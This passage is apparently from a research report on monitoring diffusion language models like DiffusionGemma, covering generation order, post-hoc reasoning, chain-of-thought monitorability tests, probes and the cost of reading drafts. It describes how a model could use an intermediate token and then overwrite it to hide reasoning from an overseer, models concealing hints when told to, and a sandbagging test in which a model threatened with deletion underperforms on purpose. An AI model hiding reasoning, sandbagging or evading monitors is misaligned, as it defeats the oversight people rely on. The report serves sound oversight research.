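In the squares and code examples, the finished text at least contains the working that the model used. In the fourth case, it leaves out a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which, as in the Fibonacci sequence, earlier terms determine the next one, and to replace the final digit with the word "Gold" in any number ending in 3. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, this would turn 5, 8, 13, 21 into 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model needs the 13 to compute later terms but must not show it.

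DiffusionGemma sometimes succeeded, often by writing the 3, computing the following terms, and then replacing the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had stabilized. In other attempts, "Gold" became its second or third most likely prediction at that position but never its first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, couldn't do the task without a chain of thought.

A reader who knows the rule can easily work out that "Gold" stands for 3, so nothing important is lost here, but the mechanism would also work for tokens a reader couldn't reconstruct. A model could write down a consideration, use it to shape the rest of the canvas and then overwrite it with something harmless. Engels and colleagues didn't find the model doing this, but their example shows why an overseer may sometimes need the intermediate drafts even if every word in the finished text is true.

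All four are selected cases, because the audit looked for the most interesting differences from ordinary models. It lists as open questions how often these behaviours occur and what triggers them. Some tasks give the model little opportunity for them. In a Collatz sequence, where each number has to be computed from the one before, the model couldn't guess more than one number ahead.

### How often does the model write out of order?

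In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured the order in which DiffusionGemma settles its tokens. They recorded the step at which the sampler first accepted each position in 600 responses to 120 prompts of six kinds.

Asaria and colleagues' main measure is a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for tokens accepted in the same step. Kendall's tau compares every pair of tokens. It is 1 if the model always accepts the left-hand token first, −1 if it always accepts the right-hand one first, and 0 if there is no tendency. If no two tokens shared a step, a score of 0.5 would mean that three quarters of the pairs were accepted in reading order.

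| Task | Order score | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma tends to generate text in reading order, but not strictly. In JSON, a format made up of labelled fields, it has almost no such tendency. If it had finished each group of 16 tokens before starting the next, most of the longer tasks would have scored about 0.95.

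The order looks more regular when tokens are compared in larger groups. For school mathematics, Asaria and colleagues found a score of 0.59 with groups of four tokens and 0.91 with groups of 64. But only four groups of 64 fit on a canvas, and the researchers timed each group by its first accepted token. The higher score therefore shows little more than that the model tends to start the earlier parts of a canvas before the later ones.

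Tokens accepted in the same step have no order among them. The network predicted each one before any of the others was on the canvas, so even a complete set of drafts can't show that one led to another. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the tokens masked models produce together are mostly line breaks, punctuation, formatting symbols and stock transitions. If DiffusionGemma behaves similarly, many of the tokens it accepts together carry no reasoning, and their lack of order may be harmless.

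The end of a response is often the first thing to settle. Asaria and colleagues had to leave out the padding after the last word, because including it gave a score of about −0.9. Engels and colleagues saw why when they asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single denoising step, the model was almost certain that every position beyond about the 55th would be padding, and the response came out at 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that position i is padding, the expected length of the response is

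Expected length = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

If the model gives text, rather than padding, a probability of 1 in each of the first 50 positions, 0.5 in each of the next five and 0 after that, the formula estimates a length of 52.5 tokens. When prompts asked for different numbers of sentences, this estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact by the third. The model therefore settles the length of its explanation before most of the content.

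The acceptance record has limits. DiffusionGemma's sampler can drop a position it accepted earlier, and it did so at least once in 380 of the 600 responses. The order scores in the other 220 were similar to the rest, so this probably doesn't affect the overall result. A position's final token also may not have appeared when the position was first accepted, because the sampler draws a new candidate at every step. Asaria and colleagues add that the network does not necessarily reason in the order in which positions are accepted.

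### Which answers wait for their reasoning?

An overseer cares more about whether the answer depends on the reasoning than about the average order of all tokens. The researchers who ran the letter and palindrome experiments tested this directly on DiffusionGemma. They used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains in which the model must compute a result and then transform it.

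In one experiment, researchers replaced some of the tokens in the model's reasoning with random ones and held these fixed at every step, so that the model couldn't repair the damage. They then counted how often the answer changed, compared with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning fixed. If the working for 17 × 6 turned into "lamp + of" and the model still answered 102, the working probably had little effect on the answer, whereas if the answer changed, the model had been relying on it.

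Random tokens are a fairer test for DiffusionGemma than for an autoregressive model, because DiffusionGemma's canvas always starts full of them. The researchers also recorded the step after which each answer stopped changing, and had three language models rate each problem's difficulty.

On harder problems, damaging the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later. When damage often changed the answer, the answer settled only after the reasoning was in place. On problems where damage made little difference, the model became confident in the answer before it became confident in the reasoning, which suggests that it wrote the reasoning to fit the answer.

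This is somewhat reassuring, since the written reasoning seems to be least faithful where the model needs it least. But the researchers chose the problems for this test, so the results can't show how common post-hoc reasoning is in ordinary use. An answer may also stay the same after some tokens are damaged because the undamaged ones contain enough of the working. The researchers didn't run the same test on Gemma 4, so it's unknown whether diffusion made post-hoc reasoning more common.

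Masked diffusion models also often find the right answer well before they finish writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked LLaDA's leading predictions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the sampler filled positions at random, which is an unusual way to run the model, the correct answer had appeared among these predictions by the halfway point in 97% of cases. With the more usual confidence-based sampler, working in blocks of 32 tokens, the figure was 24%, or 76% when the word "Answer:" was added as a prompt near the end. These percentages cover only responses that ended up containing the right answer, and a leading prediction that appears early can still change.

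### When an early answer becomes permanent

Predicting an answer early does less harm than committing to it early, because once a plain masked model has fixed its answer, any later reasoning has to fit that answer.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) classes a response as answer-first if the model fixes the answer before half of the reasoning printed ahead of it. On GSM8K, 15.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, an instruction meant to make the model reason before answering, raised the figure to 24.5%. On competition mathematics with a canvas of 512 tokens, the figure was 73.9%.

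How much of its reasoning a model writes after the answer depends heavily on the set-up. On competition mathematics, LLaDA wrote 77% of its reasoning after the answer when the canvas had 512 tokens, but only 2% when it had 1,024. *HiLo-RD* (2026) describes the same pattern in 155 problems that a masked model got wrong on a 512-token canvas but right on one twice as long. On the shorter canvas, the model committed to part of the answer near the end before it had completed the reasoning leading up to it. Dream, a diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one, wrote almost none of its reasoning after the answer at any canvas length. DiffusionGemma has a similar origin, which may partly explain why it tends to write in reading order.

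Yeom and colleagues also tested whether early commitment reduces accuracy. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one position for the answer, and kept the model from filling it until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer instead of the reasoning token raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for LLaDA and 13.9 for Dream. So the extra reasoning helped produce some answers when the model could use it. But reserving a position for the answer made the models answer much earlier than usual, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary responses.

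The printed order can also mislead when the answer comes first, because a diffusion model may have filled in the answer after much of the text below it. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and asked them to print the answer before the reasoning. For simple additions, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps. For the hardest formulas, it left the answer blank until about step 203, when much of the text below was already filled in. Across all the problems, having to print the answer first reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 69% to 57%. The accuracy of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 fell from 92% to 29%, because it had to write the answer before any working.

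Waiting to fix the answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning succeeds. LLaDA, for example, got only one of the 109 hardest problems right. The finished text may not show whether the model worked towards its answer or fixed the answer early and filled in the working around it, since either process may produce text that looks like the product of the other.

Developers can make a diffusion model generate text largely in the order it is read. When Yeom and colleagues made LLaDA finish each block of 32 tokens before starting the next, the answer-first responses on competition mathematics disappeared. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced one problem with and without such blocks. LLaDA filled the text steadily from left to right when it used blocks, but otherwise left whole stretches of arithmetic blank until late, when the words around them were already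 in place.

Developers have a commercial reason, besides legibility, to make diffusion models write roughly in reading order, because it can improve accuracy. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) found that samplers that filled only the leftmost blanks beat samplers that filled blanks wherever the model was confident by 3 to 46 percentage points on GSM8K. Filling several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. A model can therefore keep much of diffusion's speed while writing roughly in reading order, at least on math problems like these.

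### Autoregressive models also explain after the fact

The fair comparison is with autoregressive models, which also write post-hoc reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of telling, partway through the reasoning, what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would answer. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal vectors; cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer; and had another language model read the text so far.

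On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes and forced answers identified the final answer long before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. As with DiffusionGemma, the model often writes out reasoning it doesn't need on easy questions but uses its reasoning to reach the answer on hard ones.

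Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. Some of that text may have been useful checking, since stopping early slightly reduced accuracy. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

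A model's decisions to call tools matter more to overseers than its answers to quiz questions because they lead to actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could often predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Pushing the model's internal vectors toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice. An overseer who read only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the interference.

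In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting a word the model is about to write. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers, just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. Their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In another set-up, with a different model and probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to read. Han and colleagues don't deny that models decide early, but one successful probe is not enough to prove it.

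An autoregressive model can settle on an answer internally and then write a page of apparent deliberation, and it keeps no drafts that would reveal this. To detect it, an auditor needs access to the network's vectors or has to interrupt the model many times. A diffusion model predicts every position on the canvas at every step, so when the answer is on the canvas, normal operation already produces a record of how the predicted answer changed.

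### When do saved drafts make checking easier?

Drafts are most useful when a short answer and its reasoning share a canvas. If the answer settles while the positions for the reasoning still hold random tokens, the written reasoning can't have produced it. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for answers that converge in one step and are followed by many steps of persuasive explanation, since these probably came from a shallower shortcut. An answer that settles late is weaker evidence that the reasoning produced it. It may have settled late because the length of the sentence wasn't yet fixed, or the model may have computed it separately and happened to fill in the reasoning first. An auditor would still have to damage the reasoning, as in the August experiments, to see whether the answer depended on it.

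The drafts also contain some information about reliability. On Asaria and colleagues' mathematics problems, all the responses in the third that DiffusionGemma accepted with the lowest entropy were correct, compared with 67% and 62% in the other two thirds. On factual questions, entropy didn't predict correctness, perhaps because a model can recall a false fact as confidently as a true one. Detectors such as *DynHD* (2026) and *DeMTS* (2026) look for factual errors by tracking how a diffusion model's uncertainty changes over the whole run, which a detector that reads only the finished text can't do.

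Long responses reduce both the danger and the benefit. In a response of 25 canvases, an answer on the last canvas can't change the reasoning on the earlier ones. Readers can therefore still tell most of the order in which the text was written, as they can with autoregressive text, and the order is unclear only within each 256-token canvas. But the drafts of the third canvas, for example, have no position for the final answer, so they can't show whether the model has already settled on one. An auditor would have to stop the model there and force an answer, just as with Gemma 4.

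Drafts are less informative when a response has no short, separate answer. Yeom and colleagues found that making LLaDA generate text in something close to reading order made no measurable difference to its accuracy on two sets of programming problems. They suggest that this is because the body of a function and the value it returns together form the answer, so there is no separate conclusion for the model to settle on too early. For the same reason, an auditor can't look up the step at which the model "decided" what a program would do. To find out which lines constrained which others, the auditor would have to change a line in a saved draft, restart the model from that step and see what else changed. That requires the candidate tokens and their probabilities as well as the canvas, and a separate run for each line being tested. Engels and colleagues propose experiments of this kind on DiffusionGemma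 but have not carried them out.

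## Are diffusion models harder to monitor in practice?

Reading every draft takes effort, so overseers need to know how much they lose by reading only the finished text. The most direct test is to compare how much a monitor misses in finished responses from a diffusion model and from a comparable autoregressive model. Engels and colleagues ran this test on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 in June 2026 and found the two models similarly monitorable. This is the best evidence so far against a material loss, but the test covered only a few kinds of behaviour, and DiffusionGemma's responses were long enough that a difference within a single canvas could have gone unnoticed.

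### Three kinds of test

Engels and colleagues used tests that OpenAI had developed six months earlier. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three types. In each type, the testers know something about the model's behaviour independently of its written reasoning, so they can check whether the monitor is right.

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, the testers add a hint to a multiple-choice science question from GPQA. If the model picks the hinted answer much more often than before, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the reasoning.
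- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution. If an AIME problem requires a particular theorem, the monitor has to find that theorem in the reasoning. A model that solves the problem without mentioning or applying it has done part of the work out of sight.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the output itself gives something away. In one, the model has to answer a question about a chart, but the testers have removed the image. A model that claims to have completed the task is lying, and the monitor looks for signs of this.

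### How the score works

The score combines two rates: how often the monitor flags responses that it should flag (hits), and how often it passes responses that it should pass (correct rejections). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the basic form:

Score = hit rate × correct rejection rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the responses it should flag and passes 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a useless monitor from scoring well. If only 5% of responses involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but it scores zero because it catches none of the cheating. A monitor that flags everything also scores zero.

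Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer or the model would have given that answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of the 60, or two thirds. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, its raw rate is one half, and its adjusted hit rate is

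(1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, with a maximum of 1.

The correct rejection rate is the geometric mean of two figures. Suppose the monitor passes 98% of the responses written without the hint, and 80% of those where the model had the hint but chose another answer. The mean is √(0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 0.885, and the score is 0.75 × 0.885, or about 0.66.

This method can hide differences between models. In the example, a monitor that flags at least 40 of the 60 answers has a perfect hit rate. If it flags 40 for one model and 55 for another, its hit rate is perfect for both, even though the second model's reasoning mentions the hint more often.

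Two models with similar scores may also have different hit rates, because false alarms affect the score too. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares nudges that a model picks up from context with nudges that it is explicitly told to follow. In one setting, the monitor's hit rate was 46 percentage points higher with explicit nudges, but the score was only 0.33 higher. Models that refused to follow an explicit nudge often still mentioned it in their reasoning, and the monitor wrongly flagged them as influenced.

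### Six datasets out of twelve

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets in April, together with code for the score. Engels and colleagues ran both Gemma models on the 12 public datasets but could compare them on only six:

| Type of test | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on GPQA questions; the same hints in cipher; hints on other science and mathematics questions; moral judgements where the user suggests that someone was in the wrong | Hints on AIME problems; advice biased by a user's demographic details; two other versions of the moral judgements; deliberate underperformance |
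| Process | Theorems in AIME problems; theorems in GPQA physics questions | None |
| Outcome-property | None | Claims about a missing chart |

The monitor read each model's full response, including its reasoning and answer, but none of DiffusionGemma's drafts, so the comparison addresses the original worry that someone who reads only the finished text will miss something. The ciphered hints are especially relevant because a model has to decode them before using them, and a diffusion model might do the decoding in a draft that it later overwrites.

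Engels and colleagues plot a score with a 95% confidence interval for each dataset and describe the models as similar, but they don't say how large a difference they could have missed. With 100 relevant cases per model and hit rates of 70% to 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so a fall of ten points could be due to chance. Similar results on six datasets make a large general loss of monitorability less likely, but a moderate loss on one kind of behaviour could easily go unnoticed.

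### Long responses can hide a difference

DiffusionGemma's responses in these tests covered many canvases, and the model works like an autoregressive one from each canvas to the next. This probably made it look more monitorable than it would on a single canvas.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that in every 256 tokens, Gemma 4 has a 20% chance of mentioning the hint and DiffusionGemma only a 10% chance. If each stretch is independent of the others, then over n stretches the chance of at least one mention is

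1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance per stretch. Over 20 stretches, this gives 99% for Gemma 4 and 88% for DiffusionGemma, so the monitor would do well with both. Over one stretch, it would find the hint half as often in DiffusionGemma's text. These rates are invented, but they show that long responses can make a large difference in readability look small.

Engels and colleagues list monitorability within a single canvas as an open problem, and it is the most important gap in their comparison. All of DiffusionGemma's extra hidden computation happens within a canvas, so any effect of diffusion should be strongest there. A command that deletes a file can also be much shorter than a 256-token canvas. If developers build models with larger canvases, more complex reasoning will fit into one.

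A fair single-canvas test would need problems that both models can solve in fewer than 256 tokens, because short reasoning gives a monitor less to read whatever the architecture. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, so testers could run the same network both ways. That would remove most of the training differences that complicate a comparison with Gemma 4.

The existing result is still useful for harms that require long planning, because a plan that takes thousands of tokens to work out has to pass through many finished canvases, as in these tests.

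### Other possible sources of bias

DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores, which makes the two models' similar scores more reassuring. Engels and colleagues couldn't equalize the lengths because developers can't set how much either model thinks. Adjusting for length might be a mistake anyway. If DiffusionGemma writes less because it does some of its reasoning between drafts, then the shorter text is part of how diffusion affects oversight.

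Leaving out datasets could bias the result in either direction. Engels and colleagues dropped five intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, which left the monitor little to find. But the dropped datasets include some of those closest to real safety problems, such as one in which a model may answer incorrectly on purpose because it is told in the prompt that it will be deleted if it shows dangerous knowledge. Most of the remaining datasets concern hints and theorems. The one about moral judgements may also do little to show which model is harder to monitor, because OpenAI's own models were very hard to monitor on this kind of task, and a monitor that does badly with every model can't separate them.

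The only public outcome-property test gave no result because DiffusionGemma never lied about the missing chart, so it remains unknown whether a monitor would notice if the model did lie. Redwood Research suggests looking for real cases of misbehaviour in deployed models and checking how obvious they are to a weaker monitor that reads the reasoning. Researchers could also train DiffusionGemma to misbehave. Engels and colleagues propose training a version that plans during denoising and hides the plan from its final answer, which would show whether a monitor could catch what it misses in ordinary models.

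Finally, Google DeepMind audited its own model, and members of its text diffusion team contributed. This creates an incentive to present the model favourably, for instance through the choice of tests or the wording of the conclusion. But the audit also reports unflattering results, such as the necessary number that vanished from a finished text. Redwood Research wants developers to give outside experts their unredacted monitorability results and let them run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Outsiders don't need permission to experiment on DiffusionGemma, since anyone can download the model and the datasets and repeat the comparison.

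### Would a model under pressure be harder to read?

The tests did not ask either model to hide its reasoning. Research on looped models shows why this matters. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied how many times ByteDance's Ouro models run through their layers and told them not to mention the clue that had determined their answer. These are the scores for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and normally uses four loops:

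| Type of question | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the number of loops made little consistent difference. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between changes in the models' success rates and changes in monitorability, so the declines probably don't just reflect worse performance. However, eight loops is twice the default, and the logic score comes from at most 50 questions. Unlike OpenAI's scoring method, this one counts hits but does not penalize false alarms.

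When Wang and colleagues instead compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth, they found no sign that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. The models in such comparisons are trained differently, which makes a modest effect hard to see. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are better matched, but Engels and colleagues compared them only under ordinary conditions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on DiffusionGemma by asking it to conceal its use of a hint and varying the number of denoising steps. Too few steps would also make its text worse, so they would have to check that it still solved the problems.

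Indirect measures could give an earlier warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control the contents of their chain of thought. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring both abilities in DiffusionGemma. If it could solve much harder problems than Gemma 4 without a chain of thought, its good scores on the existing tests would be less reassuring.

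### Tools that read the network's internals

A monitor can use a model's internal vectors as well as its text. The paper that reports the letter and palindrome experiments also tests whether three tools that work on Gemma 4's internal vectors still work on DiffusionGemma. Success was uncertain because the two models' internal vectors become less similar in later layers.

They first trained probes on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, mostly using up to about 1,000 examples per probe. When they applied these probes unchanged to DiffusionGemma, the probes could usually still distinguish texts that fit a concept from texts that didn't. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma itself did somewhat better when attention ran in both directions, perhaps because each position can then draw on more context, although DiffusionGemma's additional training could also explain the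 improvement.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. To find a direction for happiness, for example, researchers average the internal vectors for happy examples and subtract the average for the opposite examples. They then add or subtract this direction while the model continues a neutral prompt, and a judge picks the happier output without knowing which is which. Directions from Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma, so the directions the two models share affect what DiffusionGemma writes.

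The Jacobian lens translates an internal vector into the words that it makes more likely later on. Researchers first measure how small changes at a given layer affect the final layer, averaged over a large body of text. If J is the matrix of these average effects, h the internal vector and U the model's output layer, the lens gives each token a score of

token scores = U · J · h.

When a model writes a rhyming poem, for example, the lens can show the rhyme word a line before it appears. A lens fitted to Gemma 4 also largely worked on DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues had struggled with a simpler lens that applies the output layer directly to vectors from intermediate layers, so an auditor can't assume that every tool will also work on a diffusion model.

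These results are encouraging, but detecting clickbait is much easier than detecting a hidden plan. The tools also probably transfer because DiffusionGemma began as Gemma 4, so developers would have to build and check their own for a diffusion model trained from scratch.

Diffusion also makes it harder to use such tools after the fact. An auditor who has the text of an autoregressive response can rerun the network on it and recover essentially the same internal vectors that produced each token. But a diffusion model's finished text doesn't determine which drafts led to it, so the auditor also needs either the drafts and the self-conditioning vectors, or the sampler's random seed to replay the whole process.

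*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written reasoning with reasoning in a small number of vectors. It finds that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on which kind of reasoning the model uses. If this also holds for diffusion models, an overseer with good probes might not need to read every draft, but oversight would then depend on tools that only someone with access to the network can use.

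### The cost of reading drafts

Suppose an overseer wants to see the eight most likely tokens at every position after every step. For a canvas of 256 positions and 16 steps, that comes to

8 × 256 × 16 = 32,768 entries,

or 128 times as many as the tokens in the finished canvas. The cost depends on how much detail the monitor needs:

| What the monitor reads | Entries per canvas | Compared with finished text |
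|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 256 | 1 |
| Most likely token, 16 steps | 4,096 | 16 |
| Eight candidates, 12 steps | 24,576 | 96 |
| Eight candidates, 16 steps | 32,768 | 128 |
| Eight candidates, 48 steps | 98,304 | 384 |

For a response of 25 canvases, eight candidates over 16 steps come to 819,200 entries. Writing them out as text would take even more tokens, because the monitor also needs the probabilities and some way to tell positions and steps apart. A monitor limited to about 256,000 tokens, the context length for which Engels and colleagues calculated DiffusionGemma's serial depth, would have to read the drafts in pieces.

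Storing the candidates takes relatively few resources. At 18 bits for each token and 16 for its probability, one canvas takes about 140 kilobytes, and 25 canvases take 3.5 megabytes. A developer could therefore save everything for a while and have a monitor read only a small part of it.

Most of the entries are also repetitive, because the model often predicts the same token for several steps in a row. Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out duplicates and tokens similar to the finished text. If 5% of the 32,768 entries remained, the monitor would read about 1,600 per canvas, or a little over six times the finished text. But filtering by similarity can remove what an overseer wants to see, such as a "delete" that later became "keep". Removing only exact repeats is safer but leaves more to read.

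A monitor could also read the finished text every time and the drafts only occasionally. If it reads full drafts for 1% of responses, it reads on average 1 + 0.01 × 128, or about 2.3, times as much text as it would by reading only finished text. Some of that 1% should be chosen at random, because a monitor that read drafts only when the finished text looked suspicious would miss problems that had disappeared from the final version. Probes could also trigger a reading of the drafts, since they can run at each step without producing text for a monitor to read.

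OpenAI found that another way to get more information about a suspicious response is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. With OpenAI's own models, this helped most when the monitor could read both the model's answer and the reasoning behind it. A diffusion model can also answer such questions, but it no longer has its drafts, so it would have to reconstruct them unless someone put them back into the prompt.

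Nobody knows yet whether reading drafts would catch more misbehaviour. Engels and colleagues suggest that the extra candidates could make a diffusion model more monitorable than a comparable autoregressive one. The candidates could also distract a monitor with irrelevant guesses. Testing monitors on the existing datasets, with and without the drafts, would show whether reading them is worth the extra work.

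### Other diffusion models

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of the comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, or a similar test of another diffusion model. The August experiments are evidence that DiffusionGemma's intermediate states are readable, but they did not include OpenAI's monitorability tests.

Researchers have instead been building tools that could help with such audits. *D²-Monitor* (2026) uses probes across denoising steps to recognize unsafe prompts, and these probes take little enough compute to run constantly. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracks how a diffusion model gradually settles on its output across both layers and denoising steps, by adapting a standard method for tracing a prediction back to its inputs.

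Diffusion may make some kinds of transparency easier to build in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model that has to route every prediction through a layer of explicit concepts. The model's developers chose diffusion partly because it can generate tokens in any order. If someone strengthens a concept in that layer, the model can express it wherever it fits, whereas an autoregressive model would have to express it in the next token.

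Outsiders can't run these tests on commercial diffusion models without access to their internals, but they could test open models such as LLaDA and Dream. However, the tests are informative only if the model is capable enough. Wang and colleagues had to leave the looped model Huginn out of their main comparison because it rarely used the clues in its prompts and didn't reliably follow instructions to conceal them.

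## How far do diffusion models trail the frontier, and does the gap matter?

In December 2026, the best diffusion models compete with the small, fast models that leading developers sell alongside their flagships, but not with the flagships. This gap affects how much any loss of legibility matters, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan does little damage by hiding one. Secret long-term planning is therefore a smaller danger for now. However, companies already use diffusion models as agents, and outsiders cannot inspect the most capable ones.

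### From a demonstration to a product line

Gemini Diffusion was an experimental demonstration with a waiting list. Since then, the most capable releases have come from Inception, a company in Redwood City, California, that sells access to a series of diffusion models called Mercury. Microsoft's *Mercury*, a catalogue entry, describes the first of them as a small model comparable to GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the main releases, with the comparisons and speeds that their developers or distributors gave:

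| Model | Release | Compared with autoregressive models of the time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion | May 20, 2025 | As good at coding as Google's fastest model | No figure |
| Mercury 2 | February 20, 2026 | 5 to 10 times as fast as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini | About 1,000 |
| DiffusionGemma | June 10, 2026 | Weaker than Gemma 4, from which it was made | About 1,500 |
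| Mercury 2.5 | September 8, 2026 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,107 |
| Mercury 3 | October 19, 2026 | Better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,068 |

Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* gives the release date of Mercury 2, and Microsoft's *Mercury 2* gives the speed comparison. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) introduced Google's model as experimental. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* calls Mercury 2.5 the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge. Mercury 3 followed six weeks later and, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks.

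Inception has compared each Mercury model with its competitors' small models. Those have improved quickly, so Inception has had to make a lot of progress just to stay level with them. That progress doesn't mean Mercury is catching up with the large models.

The Mercury 3 announcement includes one comparison with a larger model. TinyFish AI, which had early access, tested Mercury 3 on 50 web navigation tasks on live sites. Mercury 3 completed half, which TinyFish's cofounder described as significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol completed. The announcement gives no figure for Sol, and with only 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's score is about 14 percentage points. TinyFish also used its own browser-control software, which may suit some models better than others.

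### Mercury on a shared scale

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines about ten evaluations into its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, agent tasks, such as office work across several applications, made up 30% of the index, general abilities 30%, coding 20% and scientific reasoning 20%. The scores below for autoregressive models come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 of the index. Those for Mercury come from Artificial Analysis' *Inception*, which uses version 4.3.2, with nearly the same tests.

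| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | 38 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 12 |
| Mercury 2 | 11 |

Mercury 2.5 scored less than a quarter of what the leaders did and less than a third of what GPT-5.6 Luna did. Inception had compared it with Luna at low effort, which explains part of that difference. Inception also advertised a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2, but the index shows a gain of one point. Another autumn edition of Artificial Analysis' *Inception* puts Mercury 2 ahead of Mercury 2.5, by 14 to 12. Differences of two or three points between these models therefore mean little, though a difference of 40 points is meaningful.

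It's harder to tell whether the gap has grown. Design for Online's *Inception*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis data, gives Mercury 2 a score of 32.8 on an earlier version of the index. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with a score of 50 around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Mercury 2 went from about two thirds of the leading score to about a fifth within the year. Some of that drop reflects stronger competitors, but Mercury 2's own score also fell by more than half because Artificial Analysis had replaced some tests with harder ones.

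Mercury 2's results on individual tests suggest why the change hurt it so much. It correctly answered 77% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond but completed only 26.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which require complex work through a computer's command line. The newer index contains an even harder set of such tasks. A diffusion model can look close to the frontier on exam questions but be far behind on long practical work, which is a better guide to what it could do unsupervised.

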